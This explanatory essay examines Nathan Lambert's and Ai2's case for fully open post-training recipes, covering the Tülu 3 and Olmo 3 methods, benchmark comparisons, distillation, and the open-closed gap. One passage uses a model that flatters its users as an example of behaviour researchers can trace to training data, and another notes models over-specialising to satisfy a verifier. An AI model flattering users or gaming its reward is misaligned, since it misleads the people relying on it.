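# Nathan Lambert and Ai2's case for fully open post-training recipes

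## What do Lambert and Ai2 claim, and what makes a recipe fully open?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that builds language models and publishes how it built them. In November 2024 it released Tülu 3, a complete procedure, with data and code, for turning a raw language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows directions. It then released two model families of its own, OLMo 2 later that month and Olmo 3 a year later. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who joined Ai2 in October 2023, led the work on these procedures. He also became their most visible advocate, mainly through his newsletter, Interconnects. He and Ai2 argued that a public procedure could match what large companies do in private, and that publishing it would help research whether or not the resulting models were the best available.

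### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. A model trained only to do this is called a base model. It holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Someone who types "What is the capital of Peru?" may get another quiz question back, because many web pages list quiz questions one after another.

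Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it follow instructions, reason and use tools. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) says the term originated at OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He divides the field into three methods.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers. After training on many thousands of pairs like the Peru question and "Lima", the model answers questions instead of adding to them.

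Often no single answer is right, but a person can still tell which of two is better. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an item of preference data as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For a request to explain inflation to a ten-year-old, the chosen answer might talk about the price of sweets and the rejected one might define the consumer price index. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which came a year later, does without the reward model. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting state, measures how much more probable each answer has become, and adjusts the model so that the chosen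 answer gains more than the rejected one. In symbols, for prompt x, chosen answer c and rejected answer r, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(c|x)/π₀(c|x) − log π(r|x)/π₀(r|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result, and it doesn't require showing the model how to solve them. For example, the model makes several attempts at 17 × 24, and the program rewards an attempt only if its final number matches 408. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

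A recipe is the full procedure: the data, the methods and their order, the settings, and the tests used to decide whether a change helped. Small details matter a lot. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but the first notable models built with the method, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, came out only that autumn, after their developers had found that DPO needs a lower learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model. An outsider who knows the method but not the right learning rate may well conclude that the method doesn't work.

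### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Companies and institutes differ in how much of this they publish. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model. Customers use it through the company's service, and the weights (the numbers that training produces), data and recipe stay private. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, run it and train it further, but they don't learn what data it was trained on. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) pointed out that the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review of companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. He does not count such licences as open source.

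A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code. Olmo 3 is one example, and a more recent one is Marin "Snowball", which the nonprofit-funded Marin project released in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and Discord. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, and his main example of the middle is NVIDIA's Nemotron series, for which NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data.

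Releasing the training data and code along with the weights lets outsiders test whether particular data caused a model's behavior. If a model flatters its users, for example, a researcher with only the weights can measure the flattery and perhaps train it away. If she also has the data and code, she can look for flattering answers in the training set, remove them, repeat the training and see whether the flattery stops.

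Tülu 3 is partly open. Ai2 published the finetuning data, the training code (including code for algorithms it considered along the way) and the evaluation code, and described the data as the most important piece and usually the least transparent. But the recipe started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which are only open-weight, so others could repeat Ai2's post-training from start to finish and still not know what the base model had been trained on. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 don't have this problem because Ai2 trained and documented those base models itself.

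### Open recipes in November 2024

Lambert announced the release in an essay also titled *Tülu 3*, which begins with a short history of open recipes surging and then falling behind. The first surge came in 2023, when small groups finetuned Meta's original LLaMA on a few human-written examples and many machine-written ones. The resulting models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, felt surprisingly close to ChatGPT. A slump followed, when many people doubted that RLHF was necessary and open groups could not afford the data budgets for it, which ran from about $100,000 to $1 million. The DPO models of late 2023 brought the second surge.

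A year later, Lambert judged open recipes to be in another deep slump. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the DPO breakthrough, was arguably still the best available for open preference tuning, and it held only about 60,000 samples. Meanwhile, Meta's report on Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's on Nemotron gave hints of a process far more elaborate than anything in academic papers. Lambert later summarised Meta's version in *Interconnects* as six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the ones that scored best, finetuned on them and then ran DPO. It started each new round from the best models of the previous one. About 200 people worked on post-training at Meta. Open groups could read the outline of this process but had neither the data nor the settings to repeat it.

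Ai2 responded by setting out to beat Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 models. It would start from the same base models and publish the whole procedure.

### Three claims

The case that grew out of this contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others:

1. An open recipe can equal a company's post-training of the same base model.
2. Open recipes can stay near the best models over time.
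3. Open recipes advance the science even when they trail.

In a November 2024 essay, Lambert announced that Ai2 had "surpassed the performance of Meta's instruction versions" of Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison is well designed because both sides started from the same base model at each size, so any difference must come from post-training. But the claim is narrower than the essay's talk of a recipe for "frontier model post-training" suggests, since Meta's models at those sizes were not the best in the world. When Lambert mentions GPT-4, he refers only to its original versions, then about 20 months old, and only to "tasks they care about", meaning whatever tasks a user chooses to train for. Ai2 likewise claimed to lead models of equivalent size and some closed models on its own multi-skill evaluation.

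The second claim is closer to an ambition of Lambert's than a prediction. When Ai2 wrote that Tülu 3 "closes the gap between open and closed fine-tuning recipes", it was describing the position on the day of release. A few weeks earlier, in the October 2024 Interconnects essay *Why I build open language models*, Lambert had written that Ai2 was "barely staying above water" in the chase for capabilities and had been up to years behind closed labs on RLHF. The surges and slumps he describes also give no reason to expect a lead to last. In an interview from his time at Ai2, Turing Post reported his view that open models will never catch up with closed ones. Lambert (2026) went further in *Interconnects*, writing that the value of open models "was never to compete truly at the frontier". Both remarks concern open models in general, including open-weight ones from companies with far larger budgets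 than Ai2's, so they should apply even more strongly to fully open recipes. By June 2026 he was writing that these recipes were falling further behind. He has still kept the ambition, and at Cornell he called the rising cost of complete post-training a solvable problem, given a lot of funding and commitment.

Lambert's third claim has barely changed in two years. In October 2024 he described the OLMo models as research infrastructure more than standalone products. He called his own job "white rice research", meaning work on solid, well-documented models that might not quite beat Meta's but that other groups could build on. In *Farewell Ai2* (June 2026) he explained how this infrastructure is supposed to help. A public recipe lets researchers "ask very specific questions of training processes", and there are more such questions than Ai2 could answer alone. He conceded in the same essay that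 Ai2's models were far from the frontier even for their size, but argued that they were influential anyway.

The third claim depends partly on the second. A reader of the October 2024 essay who had used OLMo checkpoints in their own research commented that it was critical for fully open models to keep up. If a recipe falls too far behind, researchers who build on it end up studying methods that the leading labs have dropped. Lambert seems to share this concern. In June 2026 he wrote that a true open-science ecosystem would require "some catching up" on his part with how frontier labs approach post-training. Science can probably tolerate some lag, but neither he nor Ai2 has said how much.

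### Reasons for openness

Lambert's reasons for wanting open models do not depend on benchmark scores. In the Harvard lecture, he sorted supporters of open models into four groups: businesses and investors who benefit commercially, people who want scientific progress, people who fear concentrated power, and people who think nobody is entitled to control such a technology. He put himself in the second group, along with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

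Lambert's scientific argument is that open source is the foundation of education and research, and therefore of long-term innovation. The 2024 essay describes Ai2's purpose as speeding up the science of language models so that academics and regulators can keep pace with the companies commercialising them. Regulators who can examine a system directly don't have to rely on its owner for access.

Lambert extends this argument to safety, saying that more people studying a system will find more of its faults. His example is the XZ backdoor, malicious code in a widely used compression tool that an outside engineer caught in 2024. The analogy is limited because nobody can read a model's weights line by line, as an engineer can read source code. If anything, this strengthens the argument for publishing data and training code along with the weights.

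In 2024 Lambert worried that power over open AI was concentrated in Meta, because open AI in practice meant Llama and Meta could stop releasing models whenever it liked. A reader who had worked at Meta replied that Llama should help truly open projects by giving them something to build on, and Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, supported his argument within a month. Lambert's worry has also held up fairly well. By October 2026 Meta was keeping its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed, and it attached a restrictive licence to the open-weight Muse Spark Open.

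Lambert was less careful about the risks, writing in the 2024 essay that many of the dangers experts expected from open models, including disinformation, phishing and biological misuse, "have been disproven". The OLMo user objected that the paper Lambert cited showed only that existing work was insufficient to prove the risks, which is a much weaker result. Lambert's view has since shifted. GLM-5.3 gave anyone who could run it hacking abilities that Anthropic had judged in April 2026 to be too dangerous for general release. In late October he still thought the consequences had been manageable, though he admitted to being nervous about saying so. Two weeks later he called a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model "a matter of when, not if".

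This objection applies far more to capable weights than to published recipes. The OLMo user argued in the same comment that once Llama is available, adding OLMo gives bad actors very little and researchers an enormous amount. That defence works as long as fully open models are weaker than the open-weight ones already available, so it would lose some of its force if the second claim came true.

### From Ai2 to Trillium Labs

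Lambert says Ai2 occupies a rare niche between academia and industry. It has enough computing power to train solid models, though he estimated in 2024 that it could easily use ten times as much. He had come to Ai2 from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, and spent the summer of 2024 recruiting colleagues for what he described as a "big frontier post-training project", which became Tülu 3. He left Ai2 at the beginning of June 2026, and wrote that he had not got another big post-training project started since Olmo 3.

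Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, which he calls his "new post-training non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026). In *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, the introduction to his newsletter, he gives the non-profit's purpose as building the open science of frontier AI. He also discloses there that since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by experts. Both companies have a commercial stake in the field. Lambert says he took on both roles to learn more and would quit if he felt unable to speak his mind.

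## How do the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes work, and what did they match?

Ai2 began Tülu 3 by listing the skills it wanted an assistant to have: recalling knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, following instructions, general chat and safety. It then chose tests for these skills and divided the tests into a development set and a held-back set. It used the development set to guide its decisions throughout the project, and looked at scores on the held-back set only after it had made those decisions.

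### Tülu 3: prompts

Most of the prompts came from public datasets, such as WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Ai2 left out the popular ShareGPT collection because the users who shared those conversations had not agreed to let them be used for training.

Where public data was scarce, Ai2 had GPT-4o write new prompts. A model asked for thousands of maths problems tends to repeat itself, so Ai2 included one of about 250,000 personas in each request, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. This produced roughly 220,000 maths problems, 35,000 Python exercises and 30,000 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs".

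Ai2 then looked for test questions that had leaked into the training prompts, since a model can score well on questions it has seen without having the skill. The *Tülu 3* paper counts a token in a test question as matched if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also appears in a training prompt, and counts a question as leaked if more than half of its tokens match. Ai2 treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test's questions. It dropped every dataset that exceeded this limit on a held-back test. When a dataset exceeded it on a development test, Ai2 sometimes removed only the overlapping prompts, which took out 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a maths dataset. The rule catches a maths problem with changed numbers but can miss a full paraphrase.

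### Tülu 3: three rounds of training

SFT used 939,344 prompts. Ai2 kept existing answers by people or strong models, and GPT-4o wrote most of the others. Ai2 first built a separate data mixture for each skill to see how high the score on that skill could go, then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result. It later removed parts of the final mixture to test their effect. Removing the maths data lowered the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and barely changed most other scores.

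For DPO, Ai2 used 271,409 pairs of answers at 8B and 334,302 at 70B. Four models drawn from a larger pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and a random lower-rated one as the rejected answer. Some pairs included an answer from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Adding these "on-policy" pairs, which train the model on text it is inclined to write, gave better results than using other models' answers alone.

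Ai2 also divided each answer's log-probability ratio in the DPO formula by the answer's length, because people and models that judge answers tend to favour long ones. In early trials this change raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3 with the best settings and lowered it to 46.8 with the worst.

RLVR used only 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 came from the training portion of GSM8K, 7,500 from the training portion of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 14,973 were instructions with checkable constraints. The objective is to maximise

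E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the model in training, π is that model and π₀ is the model as it stood after DPO. The verifier's reward v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point: it is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The final 8B model used β = 0.05. If a correct answer has become 100 times more probable than it was before RLVR, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23, so its reward is 9.77 instead of 10. When Ai2 reduced the penalty by lowering β, models drifted further from the starting model and their average score across all tests usually fell, because they had become too specialised in satisfying the verifier.

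### What Tülu 3 matched

The table gives average scores on the twelve development tests.

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | 62.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct (7B and 72B) | 66.5 | 72.8 |

DPO added about four points at each size. RLVR added little to the average but improved scores on the tasks it targeted, raising the 8B model from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K. The 70B model beat two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (64.7) and GPT-4o mini (69.6), and narrowly beat a third, Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3). These were small, cheap models, well below the best closed models of late 2024.

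The most important comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares Tülu 3's base models. Tülu 3 leads by about two points at both sizes, but nearly all of the lead comes from the safety suite and AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges chat answers. Across the other ten tests, Tülu 3 averages 66.1 to Meta's 65.6 at 8B, and 77.7 to Meta's 78.0 at 70B. Luck also plays some part, because Ai2 kept the best of the 70B SFT runs that differed only in random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. The averages for those runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

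On the held-back tests, Meta's models lead by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. Tülu 3 wins only on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and loses on the other six tests at both sizes. Ai2 fairly points out that it can't tell whether Meta used five of the seven tests during development. But Ai2 wrote the other two itself, and Meta leads on those as well. One of them uses a Llama model as the judge, which might favour Meta. The other, IFEval-OOD, uses a program to check new kinds of constraints, and Meta leads on it by 26.1 to 24.3 at 8B and by 34.5 to 27.8 at 70B.

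Tülu 3 roughly equalled Meta's post-training on the skills Ai2 had measured and trained for, and fell somewhat short on new tests of the same skills. That is still impressive for a public recipe, given the size of Meta's post-training team. But Lambert's claim at the launch that Tülu 3 "surpassed" Meta's post-training holds only for the tests Ai2 used during development.

In January 2025 Ai2 released a version of Tülu 3 built on Llama 3.1 405B. It averaged 80.7, compared with 79.0 for Meta's own version, 75.9 for DeepSeek V3 and 81.6 for the November 2024 GPT-4o. Without the safety tests, its lead over DeepSeek V3 shrinks to one point. Ai2 noted that RLVR improved maths more than it had in the smaller models. The MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in 75 training steps.

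OLMo 2 32B followed in March. Ai2 trained the base model itself and post-trained it with an updated recipe, Tülu 3.1. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) presents the model as the first fully open one to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a suite of academic tests. Lambert called it "GPT-4 class" in Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, referring to the original GPT-4, which was then two years old. The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* reported that it matched Google's Gemma 3 27B as a base model but was weaker after post-training.

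### What Olmo 3 changed

By the time Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, the field had moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the Interconnects post *Olmo 3*, Lambert argued that fully open models had to compete on performance, not just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Ai2 published the whole process of turning raw text into a finished assistant, for 7B and 32B models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 32B base model trained first on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on a selection rich in maths and code that already contained some chains of thought, and finally on long documents. Training the 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including nine days of post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research behind the recipe, which Ai2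 developed on models of 7B or smaller and then quickly applied to the 32B model.

Post-training splits into three branches:

- Think reasons at length before answering.
- Instruct answers directly and can call tools such as a search engine. Its SFT starts from the Think SFT model, which gave better results than starting from the base model.
- RL-Zero applies RLVR straight to the base model, mainly so that researchers can study how the base model's data affects it.

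The new post-training data, Dolci, shows where the emphasis moved:

| Stage | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts | 2,253,916 examples |
| DPO | 334,302 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
| RLVR | 29,946 prompts | 104,869 prompts |

Many of the SFT examples repeat a prompt with a different solution, up to 16 times, and each example can be up to 32,000 tokens long. Each DPO pair contains an answer from a strong Qwen model and one from a much weaker Qwen model. RLVR now covers coding, where the program runs test cases, and general chat. No program can verify a chat answer, so another language model scores it between 0 and 1, which makes this part of RLVR closer to older reinforcement learning with a reward model.

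### Learning from groups of answers

Tülu 3 ran RLVR with PPO, an algorithm that trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. Olmo 3 uses a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, which is +0.75 for right answers and −0.25 for wrong ones. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Olmo 3 discards such groups and keeps sampling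 until it has a full batch of groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. This doubles them when four of eight answers are right and triples them when only one is, so very hard and very easy problems get extra weight. Ettinger and colleagues removed the division for this reason. They also dropped Tülu 3's KL penalty so the model could move further from its starting point, and they report that training stayed stable without it.

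Most of the computing power in this stage goes into generating answers. For the 32B model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 did the training, yet the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. In a simpler setup, each machine generating answers would also have to wait for the longest answer in its batch before starting new ones. Since the average answer was 14,628 tokens long and the limit was about 32,000, this could waste up to 54% of the computing. Ai2 let machines start a new answer as soon as one finished and update their weights partway through an answer. These changes, along with better handling of parallel tasks, raised speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second.

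### What Olmo 3 matched

After the November release, Ai2 continued its best 32B run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, from 750 training steps to 2,300, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extension would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The table compares both versions with Qwen3 32B, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model of the same size.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 32B |
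|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| MATH | 96.1 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

The extra RLVR produced large gains in maths and instruction following, but it lowered the chat score by five points and barely changed coding scores. The gain of 5.6 points on AIME 2025 is too big to be noise, since repeated runs on the previous year's exam typically varied by about half a point. Scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing power.

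Across the 17 tests that Ettinger and colleagues report, Olmo 3.1 averages 76.3 and Qwen3 32B averages 74.8. That lead comes entirely from IFBench, without which Qwen3 is ahead by 77.1 to 76.8. Olmo 3's RLVR prompts included constraints from IFBench's training set, so it had trained on this type of task, though not with the constraints in the test. It is fair to call Olmo 3.1 close to Qwen3 32B, which is roughly what Ettinger and colleagues claim. They also note that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens.

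However, Qwen3 32B was no longer the best open-weight model of its size. Qwen3-VL 32B, a later model in the same comparison, scored 78.8 on AIME 2025 and 96.1 on ZebraLogic. Lambert was less careful in his launch essay, calling Olmo 3 the best 32B base model without limiting the claim to fully open models. On Ai2's own tests, the older Qwen 2.5 32B base model beat Olmo 3 in maths (64.7 to 61.9) and coding (48.3 to 39.7), though it was well behind on questions it had to answer in its own words.

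The comparison with Qwen3 also doesn't isolate post-training the way the one between Tülu 3 and Llama did, because Olmo 3 and Qwen3 have different base models. Alibaba did not release the base model for Qwen3 32B, so nobody outside the company can run Ai2's recipe on it. Olmo 3 shows that a fully open project could come close to a strong open-weight model overall, but not whose post-training was better.

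### How much of the skill is borrowed?

Lambert did not count the 405B version of Tülu 3 as fully open because Tülu 3 is built on Meta's base models, according to The Decoder. Tülu 3 also used OpenAI's GPT-4o for many of its SFT answers and for its preference ratings. Another model could have supplied the ratings. When Ai2 tried other judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the model trained with Llama 3.1 405B's ratings averaged 57.2, against 57.3 with GPT-4o's.

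Ai2 built Olmo 3 on its own base model but taught it much of its reasoning through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Based on Ettinger and colleagues' dataset counts, about 78% of the 32B model's SFT examples contain answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and another 12% contain answers from DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 models then generated both the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO pairs, and Qwen3 32B scored the chat answers during RLVR. Ai2 filtered out generated reasoning that reflected Chinese political values or contained too many Chinese characters.

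Lambert defends distillation as an accessible and capable route for models of 32B and below, and industry practice supports him. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from its own largest model, and Ettinger and colleagues think this is the main reason they beat Olmo 3 7B on knowledge. But good teachers don't fully explain Olmo 3's scores. After SFT alone, its 32B model scored 66.2 on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek's own 32B distillation of R1 scored 56.3. DPO and RLVR then raised Olmo's score to 78.1, and the RLVR part of that gain came from the model's own attempts at problems.

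But Ai2 depends on other companies continuing to release their teacher models, while Alibaba controls its own. Imitation also seems to have stopped helping within this recipe, since further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made an Olmo 3 model worse.

The borrowing matters even more for Ettinger and colleagues' scientific claim that researchers can trace Olmo 3's chains of thought back to the original training data. Researchers can find the SFT example that taught the model a habit, but if QwQ-32B generated that example, they can't trace the habit any further, because Alibaba has not published QwQ-32B's training data. RL-Zero avoids the SFT and DPO examples, although its base model was already trained on some machine-written chains of thought.

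## How far behind are open recipes now, and why?

When Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026, he wrote in Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and were still losing ground. He based this on how fast other developers, closed and open-weight, were releasing models and improving their methods. Ai2's models trailed even others of the same size, so their modest size doesn't explain the gap.

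### The distance in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. In several of them, the model gets tools and a long task to finish. Most of the scores below come from the Japanese edition of its comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, as of 22 November 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, gave the score for Ergo the day after Amazon released it. The closed-model figure follows from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

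| Model | What outsiders get | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed models | Access through a service | 57–58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Weights | 46 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Weights | about 38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Weights | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B (Institute of Foundation Models) | Weights, data and code | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | Weights and much of the data | 14 |

K2 Horizon is the strongest fully open model in this comparison. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, released it on 3 September as the largest of six models. KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) reported the next day that the promised training data were still missing. By November, Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed the pre-training data, checkpoints from every training stage, logs and all the code as available.

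K2 Horizon is 28 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 40 behind the best closed models. It also scores slightly below Qwen3.8 27B, which has a fourteenth as many parameters, although K2 Horizon uses only 23 billion of its parameters per token.

People who say that open models have nearly caught up usually mean open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. EconoTimes reported that, on a separate Artificial Analysis measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model 93 days after it. Kimi's three-month gap is very weak evidence about models whose developers publish everything.

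The contrast was even greater when Lambert wrote his farewell. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists Olmo 3.1, Ai2's best reasoning model, at 13.9 on the version of the index then in use. On 7 June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) had the open-weight MiniMax M3 at 54.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, the leading closed model, at 61.4. Olmo 3.1 was about 41 points behind MiniMax M3, which was about 7 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. Olmo 3.1 has no score on the current version of the index, but it shares the top score, 89 out of 100, on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*.

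K2 Horizon makes it harder to say whether fully open models have kept falling behind since June. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index at launch, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) had scored the summer's best-known open-weight model at 57, so the gap seemed to be only ten points. Artificial Analysis then replaced several tests with harder ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 in October (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) to 46, while K2 Horizon fell from 47 to 18. K2 Horizon had probably caught up mainly on easier kinds of task. The index also scores whole models, so K2 Horizon's gains may owe as much to its size and pre-training data as to its post-training recipe.

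### Why Lambert distrusts a single number

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the topics benchmarks focus on change every 12 to 18 months, and that his confidence in benchmarks was unusually low because post-training was changing so fast. Part of the problem is that developers prepare for the tests by training models in environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to check the results. Leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, and other developers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese labs to keep up on any public test for which someone can build a similar environment. He is less confident about specialised work in law, accounting or healthcare, where training data is more private and good tests are scarce.

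Averages also hide a lot, because a model can do dramatically worse on one test without a reader of the average noticing. Lambert (2026) made this point in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* and said he had urged Ai2 not to average the results for its latest Olmo models. For example, Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a coding test, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a test of scientific work at a computer terminal, Ergo scored 21.3 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2.

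In the same February essay, Lambert expected the best open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. The later figure of 93 days may reflect real progress, a different measure, or both. Fully open projects are less likely to close the gap by buying environments, because they have less money and because a company that sells the same environment to several customers is unlikely to let one of them publish it.

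### From one pipeline to many specialists

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, relied mainly on reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek first ran RL directly on the base model and used the results to prepare examples for SFT. It then ran RL on reasoning problems, sampled and filtered new answers for another round of SFT, and finished with more RL.

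This approach became harder to manage as developers added tasks. When they train a model on maths, coding and tool use in one run, improving one skill eventually costs another. In December 2025 DeepSeek V3.2 dealt with this by training six specialists and using their answers as SFT data for a general model, which then went through a final RL run. A month later, Xiaomi's paper on MiMo-V2-Flash introduced a different way to combine specialists, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from the summer of 2026, describes the method, which works as follows:

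1. Developers train a separate model for each domain, such as maths, coding or web search, using SFT and then RL. These specialists are the teachers.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains.
3. The training software sends each answer to the matching teacher, which computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text.
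4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

At each token, the student minimises the reverse KL divergence

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(v) · log( π(v)/τ(v) )

where π(v) is the student's probability that the next token is v, τ(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the student is working out 17 × 24 and has written "17 × 20 + 17 ×". It gives "4" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each, while the maths teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. The word "reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities and not the teacher's, so the student pays most for tokens that it favours and the teacher rates as unlikely.

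MOPD gives feedback on every token, rather than one reward for a whole answer as RLVR does. It also corrects the student in situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. SFT on a teacher's answers cannot do this because the teacher rarely makes the same mistakes. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 and recorded the conversation on his last day at Ai2, said that a team with working RL software needs only small changes to add MOPD.

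Training good teachers that fit together is the difficult part. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten. NVIDIA found that it couldn't simply merge teachers whose training had differed substantially. Its explanation is that a student and teacher trained on different SFT data learn different styles of reasoning, so the student's answers are unlike the teacher's own and the teacher's feedback becomes unreliable. NVIDIA ran into this because it had developed the teachers and the student in parallel.

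NVIDIA also measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student picked up:

recovery = (final student − initial student) / (teacher − initial student)

If the student starts at 60 on some test, the teacher scores 80 and the student finishes at 76, recovery is 80%. Timbers read NVIDIA's results as showing a significant gap in most cases, though not always a large one. Lambert would like NVIDIA to release the teachers and the intermediate student so that outsiders could study the merging step without first training a dozen specialists.

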